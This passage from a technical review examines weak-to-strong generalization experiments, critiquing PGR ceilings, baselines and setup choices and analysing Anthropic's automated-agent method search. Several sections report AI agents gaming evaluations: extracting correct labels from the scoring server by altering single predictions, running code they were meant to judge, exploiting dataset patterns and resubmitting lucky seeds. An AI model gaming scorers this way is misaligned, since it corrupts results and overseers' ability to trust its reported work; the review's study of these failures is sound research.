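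Even a tie suggests that the ceiling is too low, since weak labels should not be as good as correct ones. The students benefited from a second round of selection, and their labels were the most frequent answers in ten attempts by a chat model with extensive earlier training. The ceiling model was trained for only a single round, on the datasets' own solutions. A fairer ceiling would use the students' method with correct labels, as Burns and colleagues did when they gave both student and ceiling extra training on conversation text.

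Other studies have the same problem. Yang and colleagues report that their final student beat the ceiling model on the hardest MATH problems, but the student had learned from contrasting pairs of solutions, while the ceiling model had seen only correct ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), a student that learned from a weak model's attempts at interactive science tasks outscored a ceiling model trained on expert demonstrations. The students trained with ANCHOR in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* effectively tied with their ceilings on familiar data, passing them by an average of 0.11 points.

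A ceiling that is too low inflates every positive PGR, including those below 1. If better training on correct labels could raise Llama 3 70B's GSM8K score by another 10 points, the best student's PGR would be 0.43 instead of 1.21. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes an additional measure that compares the student with a strong model trained directly on the supervisor's correctly labelled data, so it does not use the ceiling. If the directly trained model does better than the student, there is no reason to use the weak labels.

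### Why naive finetuning does worse here

Written answers may pass on more of a supervisor's faults than class labels do, because a wrong written solution trains the student on every step of a bad argument, while a wrong yes-or-no label contains only one error. A student that is already a trained assistant may also have more existing ability for this training to damage. Yang and colleagues' results help to separate these two explanations, because their students were base models that learned from written answers.

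The table compares their results with those for assistants in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*. The base models' scores before training were measured with four of the supervisor's answers in the prompt. OlympicArena is a set of very hard problems from several subjects.

| Supervisor | Student | Test | Supervisor | Student before training | Student after naive finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
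| Gemma 2B | Llama 2 70B (base) | GSM8K | 25.2 | 56.5 | 29.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3 70B (base) | OlympicArena | 11.8 | 8.6 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (assistant) | chat | 22.8 | 35.2 | 23.4 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama3-8B-Instruct (assistant) | chat | 21.8 | 26.5 | 14.1 |

In the first three rows, the student ended within four points of its supervisor, wherever it had started. Llama 2 70B lost more than either assistant, relative to its performance with a good prompt. So a student can get worse without being a trained assistant, and the written answers seem to be what moves it toward its supervisor's level. Whether the student gains or loses then depends on where it started. Llama 3 70B started below its supervisor and rose slightly, while the Qwen assistant started well above its supervisor and fell.

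The pull is not always so strong. In the filtering study, the Deepseek base model scored 14 points higher than its chat supervisor on GSM8K with naive finetuning. There is also no sign that longer answers with written reasoning did harm in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*. Llama's PGR on GSM8K was 0.07 when it was trained on full solutions and −0.06 when it was trained on bare final answers, though in both cases the difference between student and supervisor was within the noise.

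The quality of the answers matters more than their length. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* also gave the 3B supervisors preference training before they wrote their answers. After this training, the Qwen supervisor scored 37.8, slightly above its student's starting score. Naive finetuning on the new answers left the assistants' scores about where they started, at 35.9 for Qwen and 27.2 for Llama. An assistant therefore seems to lose ability mainly when the answers are worse than those it could already write.

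None of these experiments trained an assistant on class labels alone, which would most directly separate the two explanations. The closest is Jeon and colleagues' chatbot test, where the student learned from its supervisors' preferences between replies rather than imitating replies they had written, and the PGR was positive.

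## Earlier methods re-tuned, and new ones found by AI agents

Many of the comparisons so far are hard to trust because the baselines were poorly tuned. For a study that Wen and colleagues published at Anthropic in April 2026, two of its authors spent seven days tuning four earlier methods. The best one recovered 23% of the performance gap on chat data. A team of AI agents then searched for better methods and reached 97%. But the agents could check every attempt against the test set, which inflates their scores by an unknown amount. Anthropic later tried one of the agents' methods on a production model, and it made no clear difference.

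### The earlier methods after a week of tuning

The weak supervisor is Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the strong student is Qwen3-4B-Base, which has eight times as many parameters and belongs to a later generation of the same family. Wen and colleagues chose this pair because the gap between the models is large, the supervisor does better than guessing, and each finetuning run takes less than two hours.

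They built three datasets in which each question has two possible answers. Each dataset has one test split that resembles the training data and one that differs from it.

| Task | Training data and similar test | Different test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat: which of two replies is better | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 |
| Math: whether an answer is correct | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025, a school competition |
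| Code: whether a program is correct | easy to medium problems from TACO | medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

Here the supervisor and student learn from the same kind of data, and only the test changes. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, the supervisor labelled unfamiliar material, which is a harder condition.

The two authors tuned these four methods:

- naive finetuning on the weak labels
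- finetuning on only those weak labels about which the supervisor is confident
- unsupervised elicitation, which starts from the strong model's own answers to a prompt
- critic training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor judge.

They also ran the strong model without training, using a prompt that Anthropic had optimized for its own base models.

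Most of these baselines had a PGR of around 0.2, and the best on chat was 0.23. The best on code must have been about the same, because Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the news post about the study, describes a later score of 0.47 as double the human baseline. The study shows the remaining scores only in a chart, with standard-error bars.

The 0.23 may well come from naive finetuning. Two of the study's charts mark the human result with a grey square, captioned as the strongest human baseline in one and as the baseline from Burns and colleagues in the other. If both squares show the same result, none of the alternatives beat naive finetuning, the simplest method, on chat after a week of tuning.

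A PGR of 0.23 is close to what we would expect from the original experiment. Of the three tasks, chat preferences are the most similar to OpenAI's reward-modeling setting, where naive finetuning almost never recovered more than 20% of the gap. The new result comes from different models and public data, and part of the test data differs from the training data, so it is a fairly good sign that the small gain on preference data was not specific to OpenAI's setup.

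The re-test leaves out the auxiliary confidence loss and bootstrapping, the two methods that Burns and colleagues promoted most, so it adds no evidence about them.

### Nine agents and 800 hours

The search used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, each working as an agent in its own isolated computing environment. The agents could train models, reuse the baseline code, post findings to a shared forum and exchange programs. To test an idea, an agent sent its student's predictions to a separate server that held the correct answers and returned a PGR. Wen and colleagues set no limit on the number of submissions.

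Each agent began with a deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weights of the training examples. In a comparison run without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, mainly self-training, and their best PGR was almost three times the human baseline, or a little under 0.7. With the directions, the best PGR reached 0.97 after five days, or 800 hours of combined work by the nine agents, and computing and model use cost about $18,000.

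Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents outperformed human researchers, but the figures are better read as a comparison of tuned older methods with new ones. The two authors were tuning four existing methods, while the agents could invent any method and started from the authors' code. The agents also worked about seven times as long, since two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours.

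The agents' methods also include some that aren't weak-to-strong generalization in the original sense. Any method that gets the strong model to perform well counts in the study, even if the gain doesn't come from generalizing beyond the weak labels. Several of the discovered methods rely heavily on judgments the strong model can already make without a supervisor.

The study describes five of the methods in detail:

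| Method | Main idea | PGR on chat |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | train for confident answers that do not depend on the order of the replies | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | correct the weak labels using the strong model's own opinion | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | train on the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the strong model's representation | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | train on the most confidently labelled half, then on everything at half the learning rate | 0.68 |
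| Epiplexity | soften the labels of examples from which a trial model learned little | 0.62 |

The MDL curriculum closely resembles a baseline, training on confident weak labels, which reached a PGR of no more than 0.23 even after tuning. The agents' version trains on the confident half of the data for two passes, then on the full data for three. It is possible but surprising that adding a second phase would raise PGR to 0.68. Better settings or a favorable choice of runs could explain some of the difference.

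The method that scored 0.93 uses CCS, which searches the student's internal activations for a direction that separates true from false without using labels. The method gives less weight to examples on which this direction and the supervisor disagree. After one pass of ordinary training, it makes small random changes to the student and moves it toward those that make its answers more confident and less dependent on which reply comes first. This stage uses no weak labels and, like the 2023 confidence loss, rewards the student for being confident in its own answers.

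The final answer combines 16 students trained with different seeds. If the strong ceiling is a single model, some of the 0.93 PGR comes from combining models, which generally raises accuracy whatever the labels are. A ceiling that also combined 16 models would make the comparison fairer.

### Correcting the weak labels with Bayes' rule

The EM posterior treats the supervisor's reliability as uncertain and combines the supervisor's answer with the strong model's prior prediction to estimate which reply is better. It is named after expectation-maximization (EM), a standard technique that alternates between estimating hidden facts, here the correct labels, and refitting a model to those estimates.

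1. Ask the untrained strong model which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders of the replies. Three prompts and two orders give six answers. Each is a margin, meaning the log-probability of "A" minus that of "B".
2. Turn the margins into a prior probability π that reply A is better.
3. Describe each example by four features: the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, the spread of the margins, and whether the supervisor and the strong model agree.
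4. From these features, estimate the supervisor's reliability on this kind of example. Let t be the probability that it picks A when A is better, and f the probability that it picks A when B is better.
5. Calculate a new soft label with Bayes' rule. Sharpen it where the evidence is clear and soften it elsewhere.
6. Train the student on the new labels, use its predictions to estimate the supervisor's reliability again, and recalculate the labels. Do this twice.

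If the supervisor picks A, the new label is

$$P(\text{A is better}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose the supervisor chooses A, but the strong model gives A a prior of 0.3. If the supervisor is fairly unreliable on such examples, with t at 0.7 and f at 0.4, the new label is 0.21/0.49, or 0.43, which still favors B. If the supervisor is reliable, with t at 0.9 and f at 0.1, the label rises to 0.79. If t and f are equal, the supervisor's choice carries no information and the label stays at 0.3.

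Estimating t and f is difficult because there are no correct labels. The method picks the values that best explain how often the supervisor chooses A, which should happen with probability πt + (1−π)f. This works only if the prior is informative. If the strong model has no opinion, π is 0.5 for every example and the probability is (t + f)/2. The data then cannot distinguish a useful supervisor with t at 0.9 and f at 0.3 from a useless one with both at 0.6, because each would choose A 60% of the time.

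Step 3 may have another weakness. Whether the two models agree depends on the supervisor's label, which t and f are supposed to predict. If the strong model favors A and the two agree, the supervisor must have chosen A. A fit can therefore match the weak labels very well by treating the strong model as always right, and the new labels then drift toward the strong model's initial predictions. The published pseudocode is only a summary, so the real program may prevent this.

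The strong model's initial opinions probably don't fully explain the method's result. Prompting the model without training was one of the baselines, and it apparently scored no higher than 0.23 on chat. Averaging over several prompts and both orders should improve on a single prompt, but a rise to 0.78 would be remarkable. Running the method with random labels in place of the supervisor's would show how much the supervisor's labels contribute.

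### Choosing examples by overlap density

The overlap density method changes which examples the student is trained on, but not their weak labels. It represents each example by its embedding, a list of numbers taken from one layer of the untrained strong model, and scores the example on four measures.

- **Predictability.** A simple classifier learns to predict weak labels from embeddings on part of the data, then predicts them for the rest. An example scores well if the classifier gives its weak label a high probability.
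- **Smoothness.** This is the share of its nearest neighbors with the same weak label.
- **Density.** An example scores well if its neighbors are close, so that it lies in a well-populated region.
- **Moderate uncertainty.** The preferred examples are those to which the supervisor gives a probability of about 0.89 or 0.11. The agents' reasoning was that an extremely confident label may come from a shortcut, and a very uncertain one is mostly noise.

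The method puts the four scores on a common scale, adds them with different weights, and keeps the best half of the examples while balancing the two classes. The student then trains on this half with the ordinary weak labels.

Much of this resembles the probe-based filters that failed in EleutherAI's test. One difference is that the agents discarded half of the examples and EleutherAI discarded a tenth, so the agents' filter could in principle remove far more errors.

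Like TopoFilter, though, the first two measures catch scattered errors, which strong students can already overcome, but miss errors that a supervisor makes across a whole group of similar replies. The jump to 0.75 is therefore hard to explain from the pseudocode. The preference for moderately uncertain labels may matter more than it appears to, or the agents may have found settings that suit this dataset.

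Wen and colleagues give overlap density as an example of an "alien" idea, but its name and general aim come from human research. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* introduced overlap density in December 2024, with a proof that the weak-to-strong gain depends on it. The agents' score does not directly measure whether an example contains both an easy and a hard pattern, so their method is new in its details, and the earlier results do not automatically support it.

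### What the best of many runs can show

The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they could run the same method with many seeds and keep the highest-scoring run. In the most extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, picked the best by test score, used that model to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that "essentially our test set is a validation set". A validation set is used to choose between models, so the winner's score on it is no longer a fair estimate of its performance.

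A small calculation shows the size of the problem. Suppose a method has a true average PGR of 0.20 and that individual runs vary around this in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The method never improves. The only thing that changes is how many runs the agent can choose from:

| Number of runs | Expected lead of the best run, in standard deviations | Expected best PGR |
|---|---|---|
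| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.45 |
| 400 | 2.97 | 0.50 |

The last row is realistic, since 800 hours is enough for 400 two-hour runs. A worthless change to the method could therefore appear to more than double its PGR.

Luck of this size would still leave the best score well below 0.97. The standard deviation would have to be about 0.25 for the best of 400 runs to rise from 0.23 to 0.97 by chance. Noise that large is typical of model pairs with a small gap between supervisor and ceiling, but the study's pair was chosen for its large gap. However, even a standard deviation of 0.05 would add 0.13 to the best of 100 runs, so small differences between the discovered methods, such as 0.78 against 0.75, are not meaningful.

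Repeating the loop is worse than choosing once, because part of a lucky model's lead is real. Suppose half of the variance between runs is true differences in quality and half is luck on the test questions. The best of 100 runs would then score 0.45 on the test and about 0.33 on new questions. The next generation learns from a model that is truly better than average, so the gain can build up over rounds.

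Such a gain is real, but it comes from using the correct test labels to choose the model, so someone who trains a new student with the same method should not expect to get it. Nobody has those labels in the situation that weak-to-strong training is meant to imitate.

Selection also makes the agents' progress over time ambiguous. Late in the search, PGR kept rising although the methods became no more complex. This eases Wen and colleagues' worry that the agents would pile up tricks that suit only one dataset. But selection also produces this pattern, since the best score so far cannot fall as more runs accumulate.

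The agents also scored well by exploiting patterns in the data, running the code they were supposed to judge, or extracting correct labels from the scoring server. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries. Its examples don't include lucky seeds, and neither account of the study makes clear how much lucky seeds contributed to the 0.97.

Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With any practical limit, the agents rationed their attempts.

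Later work with similar agents suggests that this behavior is common. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set Claude agents to reduce problems such as deception and flattery in small open models. A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those were re-runs of the same model in the hope of a better score. Only one confirmed case, a re-run, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

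The research group Arcadia Impact reports in *automated alignment runs are hard to study* that it saw the same thing in tasks unrelated to weak-to-strong training. One of its agents decided that the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row. On another task, where a language model graded a blog post, all the agents ended up resubmitting almost the same text. A commenter on Arcadia Impact's post had allowed an agent 20 submissions and told it that only a hidden test counted. The agent's last 13 submissions were versions of one algorithm with different seeds.

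A hidden test is still the best safeguard, because selection cannot inflate a score that the agents never see. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the top score among roughly 150 methods is biased upwards, and they held back a separate benchmark for each problem. On all ten problems, the method with the highest visible score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. So those agents had found real improvements, but their task was different, and the result does not confirm the 0.97.

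### Transfer to math and code

Wen and colleagues kept math and code out of the main search, then used them to test two of the methods found on chat. They allowed themselves to tune each method's settings but not to add or remove parts.

| Method | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Best method on chat | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| The other method | 0.75 | worse than no gain |

The math and code results are the strongest evidence that the agents found something useful. A seed that happens to suit one set of chat questions should not help on math, so luck in the search is unlikely to explain the math score of 0.94. The code score of 0.47 is about half the chat score but still twice the best human-tuned result.

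The transfer is also limited because both new tasks used the same two Qwen models, so a method could work on both tasks and still depend on some peculiarity of that pair. It is unclear which labels the researchers used for tuning. If they chose settings by test score, they reintroduced some of the same selection, though presumably over far fewer runs.

The data for math and code is also easier to exploit. Wen and colleagues chose chat for the search because agents could solve the other two tasks without using the supervisor or the strong model's abilities. On math, for example, the most frequent answer to a problem is often correct. Methods built on such patterns did well even on the test split that was supposed to differ from the training data. Tuning a method designed on chat could still favor settings that exploit these patterns, even though the method was not built around them.

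The weaker method failed on code because it relies on the strong model's predictions before training, which are much less accurate on code than on math. This explanation fits the EM posterior, because an uninformative prior makes it impossible to tell a good supervisor from a bad one. The study does not state whether the EM posterior was the method that failed.

Before using such a method on a new task, someone would need correct labels to check whether the strong model's predictions before fine-tuning are accurate. EleutherAI reached the same conclusion about the methods it tested.

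### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, using its own training systems and a dataset of preferences about helpful chat replies. The best of several configurations improved the score by 0.5 points, which Wen and colleagues describe as within the noise. The typical effect was probably smaller.

Anthropic's news post and the technical account by Wen and colleagues differ on which method Anthropic tested in this trial. In the news post, Anthropic calls it the agents' "most effective method". Wen and colleagues identify it as the EM posterior and call it one of the top-performing ideas. It scored 0.78 on chat, well below the CCS method's 0.93 and the overall best of 0.97. The technical account is more specific and more likely to be right.

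The difference matters because the news post's wording has spread. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the effect vanished when Anthropic applied the winning method to its production model. If the technical account is right, the null result applies to one of the weaker discoveries, and nobody has reported a trial of the winning method at that scale.

Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the strong model's margins being too small on the production data to correct the weak labels. They had asked the model to answer with only a letter, A or B. Letting it reason before choosing might have produced clearer preferences, but they did not try this. Their explanation is plausible because the method depends heavily on the prior, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and no experiment has tested it yet.

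Despite this failure, methods found on small models can still work on larger ones. Chen and colleagues applied their agents' methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as those used in the search, and the improvements largely held up. The step from a 4-billion-parameter open model to a commercial one is probably much bigger, and it also involves different data and training systems, so the Sonnet trial cannot isolate the effect of size.

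### Repeating the result

The code and data are public, so other researchers can test these claims much more easily than OpenAI's original ones. SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a summary of the repository's notes, lists all three datasets, the agent system, the scoring server and a license that allows almost any use. Both models are available to download.

The repository includes the naive, confident-label, critic and unsupervised-elicitation baselines, plus a version of unsupervised elicitation that puts examples in the prompt. The main experiments left that version out because Qwen3-4B-Base made poor use of the examples. According to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization and PGR Metric*, another summary of the same notes, the code comes with stored baseline results, so outsiders can compare their runs with the original ones on each dataset. OpenAI's anonymized plots do not allow this comparison.

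Anyone who repeats the agent search has to run it carefully. In the simplest mode, the agent works on the same computer as the correct labels and can read them, so a high score is not evidence that its method works. The other modes isolate the agent and keep the labels on the server. This prevents direct copying but not selection, because the agent can still submit many runs and keep the luckiest.

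Repeating a discovered method takes much less time than repeating the search, which used 800 hours. A single run takes less than two hours, so even a method that combines 16 seeds needs only a small fraction of the search time. Neither of Anthropic's accounts identifies the method that scored 0.97, which is an obstacle to replicating it. The CCS method, at 0.93, is the closest in score with published pseudocode.

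As of early December 2026, no one outside Anthropic appears to have published a replication of the 0.97 result. A convincing replication would fix the method and its settings in advance, train with new seeds on a different pair of models, and report the average score on preference data not used in the search. Comparing the method with naive finetuning that is tuned as carefully and combines the same number of models would show how much of the lead comes from the method itself.

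## Which setup details change the result

Two groups can train the same models on the same questions and get very different PGRs because of choices that papers often describe only in an appendix. Some of these choices change PGR by 10 points or more, as much as many of the added methods do. Few replications vary one choice at a time, so much of the evidence comes from side experiments by Burns and colleagues.

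### When training stops

A student tends to learn the task first and its supervisor's mistakes later. Burns and colleagues found that when the gap between student and supervisor was wide, the student's true accuracy often peaked before the end of the first pass through the data. When the gap was narrow, accuracy usually rose throughout training.

On the language tasks, stopping each run where accuracy on correct labels was highest raised PGR by about 15 points over the end of training. Stopping based on weak labels, which is possible in practice, raised it by only about 5 points. Burns and colleagues call the use of correct labels "cheating" and kept it out of their main results. A study that uses correct labels to decide when to stop will report a higher PGR than one that doesn't, even if the training is otherwise identical. Part of the 15-point gain is also luck, because the highest of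 many noisy scores tends to overstate a model's accuracy.

The stopping rule also affects comparisons between methods. With a wide gap, switching from weak to correct labels for stopping improved naive finetuning by about 15 points and the confidence loss by only about 5. Stopping every run on correct labels would therefore shrink the advantage of the confidence loss by about 10 points. Studies with no early stopping could have the opposite bias. For example, Lang and colleagues kept the default settings of OpenAI's code, which don't include early stopping. Their naive students had no protection against late overfitting, which may have made the rival losses look better.

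In reward modeling, peeking added about 5 points. Peeking and extra training on the conversation text together raised PGR to 30–40%, compared with roughly 10% for naive finetuning. Burns and colleagues note that this would make reward modeling, their least encouraging setting, competitive with the other two.

### The gap between the models

The confidence loss seems to work largely by preventing this late overfitting. Students only slightly stronger than their supervisors overfit much less, so the loss has little to prevent. This would explain why it did so little for most pairs of small open models, as the 2023 plots suggested.

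Narrow gaps still matter in practice because the plan Burns and colleagues sketch for supervising superhuman systems may only need to bridge about four orders of magnitude in effective compute. Their best-known result, the jump to nearly 80%, comes from a gap of about seven orders of magnitude. The gap between EleutherAI's two models is less than four, but by EleutherAI's method of estimating compute, pairing the same supervisor with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 would reach four. A well-funded group could therefore run an open replication at the scale of the plan.

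### Which mistakes the supervisor makes

Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal features for SciQ questions and tested three kinds of label error. Students easily overcame one of these, randomly flipped labels.

- **Errors the student can copy.** The supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce it exactly. The student barely improved on it.
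- **A mixture.** The researchers added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

They then finetuned language models on correct labels with errors deliberately added, matching the error rate of a real supervisor. In some versions the errors fell on the longest or shortest prompts, and in others on the questions where the strong ceiling was least confident or most confidently correct. PGR varied widely between versions. Students learned the errors on long prompts much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors.

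On yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic connects copying to the gain. Let a be the supervisor's accuracy, r the share of its correct labels that the student agrees with, and e the share of its errors that the student repeats. Then

$$\text{student accuracy} = ar + (1-a)(1-e), \qquad \text{agreement} = ar + (1-a)e$$

Suppose the supervisor is 70% accurate and the student agrees with 95% of its correct labels and 60% of its errors. The student then agrees with the supervisor 84.5% of the time and is 78.5% accurate. That is 8.5 points above the supervisor's accuracy, even though the student repeats most of the supervisor's errors.

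The difference between the two formulas is (1 − a)(1 − 2e), so agreement falls below the student's accuracy only if the student repeats fewer than half of its supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues saw this in a few settings where the confidence loss worked best. With naive finetuning, agreement was consistently high and often well above the supervisor's accuracy.

Replications rarely use the original kind of supervisor, and reporting e would show whether that has changed how easily the student copies errors.

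### Soft and hard labels

In the 2023 experiments, only the chess task used hard labels, so the results do not separate the effect of label type from the effect of the task.

Soft labels may help because they should weaken the effect of the supervisor's wrong answers more than its right ones. Suppose the right answer is "yes", and the student gives it a probability of 0.8 while the supervisor gives it 0.4. With cross-entropy, the push toward "no" is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.4. Rounding the supervisor's label to "no" doubles the push to 0.8. When the supervisor is right and 95% sure, rounding changes the label by only 0.05. Burns and colleagues found that their supervisors' confidence usually matched how often they were right, so errors were most common among the uncertain labels, which rounding changes most.

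Soft labels carry more information than hard labels about how the supervisor behaves, which could make the supervisor easier to imitate. A clean test could compare students trained on soft labels from one set of supervisors with students trained on the same labels after rounding, keeping everything else fixed.

### Accuracy, ROC AUC and saturated datasets

EleutherAI used ROC AUC, which, unlike accuracy, ignores any benefit from moving the cutoff between "yes" and "no". The cutoff seems to matter for confidence losses, because Burns and colleagues got negative results with them when the classes were very unbalanced or when they left out the step that balances "yes" and "no" predictions. EleutherAI's library saves both metrics for every student, so anyone who reruns it can calculate PGR with each metric without extra training.

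Some results on preference data are hard to compare because the setups present replies differently. In the original reward-modeling setting, the model scored two replies and its prediction depended on the difference between the scores, so overrating both equally did not change the prediction. The code that Burns and colleagues released presents one reply at a time, so the same error would lower accuracy.

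Datasets can also be too easy. EleutherAI dropped four saturated datasets, all of which are among the 22 used for the original medians. The anonymized plots don't show whether the GPT-4 models had also saturated them. A few such datasets would not move a median much but could badly distort an average.

On other datasets, larger models do worse even when trained on correct labels, so the ceiling falls as models grow. Burns and colleagues list these datasets among the cases where the confidence loss helped little or did harm. Researchers should set their rule for excluding datasets before they see the students' results, because it is easy to find a reason to drop an unfavorable dataset.

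### Full finetuning, low-rank finetuning and probes

Burns and colleagues (2023) found that low-rank finetuning brought no improvement at any rank they tested, so EleutherAI's use of it is unlikely to explain why its student models beat their supervisors so consistently.

Training only a linear probe on a frozen model makes a bigger difference. In the 2023 experiments, probes showed the same broad trends as finetuning but were less accurate. With correct labels, they averaged 72% on a subset of the language tasks, compared with 82% for finetuning. Bootstrapping and the confidence loss looked promising in early tests with probes, but bootstrapping gave only small improvements on language tasks with full finetuning. Success with probes is therefore only a first indication that a method works.

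Another result suggests that students trained on weak labels represent more correct answers internally than they give. The team finetuned models on weak labels, then trained a probe on their activations with correct labels. The probe reached 78% accuracy, clearly better than the students' own answers and six points above a probe on the original models. Training on weak labels had made the right answers easier to read from the activations, even where the students still answered wrongly.

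### How the ceiling is trained

The averages of 72% and 82% could both serve as a strong ceiling, since both come from training on correct labels. Suppose a supervisor scores 62% and its student 70%:

- With a ceiling of 82%, PGR is (70 − 62) / (82 − 62) = 0.40.
- With a ceiling of 72%, PGR is (70 − 62) / (72 − 62) = 0.80.

The student is the same in both cases. A bad learning rate, too little data or too few passes can lower a ceiling just as much as a weaker training method. The PGRs above 1 in earlier sections suggest that this is common, at least for written answers.

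Researchers can legitimately use correct labels to tune the ceiling, because it is only a reference point. They should still choose its settings on validation data, because choosing the settings with the best test score would make the ceiling too high.

For a single model pair and dataset, a poor ceiling multiplies every PGR by the same factor, so it does not change which method scores highest. But it distorts comparisons between datasets, model pairs and papers.

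### The student without any weak labels

The most commonly missing control is the strong model's score before training on weak labels. Researchers can measure this with zero-shot prompting, which means describing the task to the model and asking for an answer. Suppose the strong model scores 77% this way, but 75% after training on labels from a supervisor that scores 60%. Training on the weak labels made the model worse, but if the ceiling is 80%, PGR is still 0.75, which looks like a success.

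In the original chess experiment, the GPT-4 models had seen many games by fairly strong players during pretraining, so they could solve some puzzles without further training, and larger models solved more. Burns and colleagues report that some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without further training.

Even with correct labels, models finetuned only on easy puzzles improved on the average puzzle but not on puzzles rated 2000 or higher, where they did about as well as models that had not been finetuned, or slightly worse.

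On language tasks, the control matters most for the largest models, because a short prompt can achieve much of what naive finetuning does. Burns and colleagues tested prompts on seven of the 22 datasets. Most model sizes did poorly, but the largest did much better. They rivalled finetuning on many tasks when the prompt included five correctly labelled examples. With five weakly labelled examples instead, they matched or beat naive finetuning on thousands of weak labels, though finetuning with the confidence loss was generally still better.

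These scores may overstate how well prompting works, because the models had probably seen similar questions during pretraining. Burns and colleagues suspect that this exposure helps prompting more than it helps finetuning.

Without a baseline for the untrained student, a gain over the supervisor cannot be credited to the supervision, because the student may already have known the answers. Wen and colleagues included a zero-shot baseline with a carefully optimized prompt, and Somerstep and colleagues judged success against the untrained model. Neither EleutherAI's experiments nor OpenAI's released code includes such a baseline.

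The control, a prompted base model, can score too low if its prompt is poor, because the model may not give its answer in the requested form even when it can solve the task. Training on weak labels teaches the student this form, so the student can outscore the control even if it learns nothing else from the labels. Including a few examples in the prompt reduces this problem.

### How much pretraining the effect needs

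If the student's knowledge comes from pretraining, weak-to-strong generalization should disappear in a student with too little pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with checkpoints saved at different points during pretraining. The students were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and the supervisors were 1-billion-parameter models from the same families. The tasks were CAI-Harmless and HH-RLHF, with 4,000 examples for each stage, one pass over the data and five seeds.

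Students trained from roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints did not beat their supervisor. As pretraining continued, student accuracy rose past the supervisor's and then levelled off, with random ups and downs. The pattern was the same for OLMo and for both datasets.

If Yao and colleagues count Pythia's 154 checkpoints in order, the fifteenth comes at step 4,000, which is less than 3% of the way through pretraining rather than about 10%. Pythia's developers saved 11 checkpoints by step 512 and then one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000.

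The early failures may have occurred because the students were not yet strong. A 7-billion-parameter model that has barely begun pretraining may know less than a 1-billion-parameter model that has finished it. The charts compare each student with its supervisor but do not show a ceiling for each checkpoint, so they cannot rule this out. Yao and colleagues also found that a student's accuracy closely followed how well a linear probe could read the correct answers from the same checkpoint before weak training. For Pythia on CAI-Harmless, the probe's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in student accuracy. This fits the explanation, since the probe also measures how much the model already knows about the task.

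They also prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that a student starting from random weights learns almost nothing even from correct labels, while one with good enough starting weights stays close to the truth. In their simulations, students with good starting weights quickly outperformed the supervisor, then slowly fell back toward its level as training continued, similar to the overfitting that early stopping is used to prevent. Too high a learning rate ruined every student, however good its starting weights.

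For most replications, pretraining is not a likely source of disagreement, because they use finished models that are far past this threshold.

### Three open codebases

A new replication can start from one of three public codebases. Burns and colleagues' codebase is closest to the 2023 method, EleutherAI's covers the most datasets, and Wen and colleagues' has the most demanding tests.

| | OpenAI | EleutherAI | Anthropic Fellows |
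|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | yes-or-no questions from 5 datasets, plus a separate image program | yes-or-no questions from 25 datasets, 4 of them saturated | two-way choices in chat, math and code |
| Models | GPT-2 in four sizes, Qwen from 1.8B to 72B | Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B | Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervising Qwen3-4B-Base |
| Losses and methods | cross-entropy (default), confidence, product | confidence (default), cross-entropy, entropy, confidence window; also probes and filters | weak labels, confident weak labels, unsupervised elicitation, critic training |
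| Seeds | 0 by default; the seed also changes the data split | number of seeds not reported | error bars for baselines; agents could keep their best seeds |
| Held-out tests | one test set from the same dataset, no validation set | test set with correct labels, validation set with weak labels | one similar and one different test split for each task |

OpenAI's plotting notebook calculates each run's PGR from that run's student score and the supervisor and ceiling scores averaged over all seeds. Averaging makes the gap between supervisor and ceiling more stable, but if one seed happens to produce an easier test set, the student's higher score counts as a gain even if its own supervisor benefited just as much. To measure the spread of PGR across seeds, it is better to use each seed's own supervisor and ceiling scores.

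The Anthropic tests are harder, but anyone reusing them should guard against agents gaming the scoring. Wen and colleagues found that the agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing a single prediction, resubmitting and checking whether PGR rose. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

The code data contains programs written by several language models. The agents grouped the programs by likely author and worked out which groups were correct more often. Such shortcuts can also work on the different test split, so a new dataset is a better check.

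### A reporting checklist

Each item below would have settled a question that at least one of the studies leaves open.

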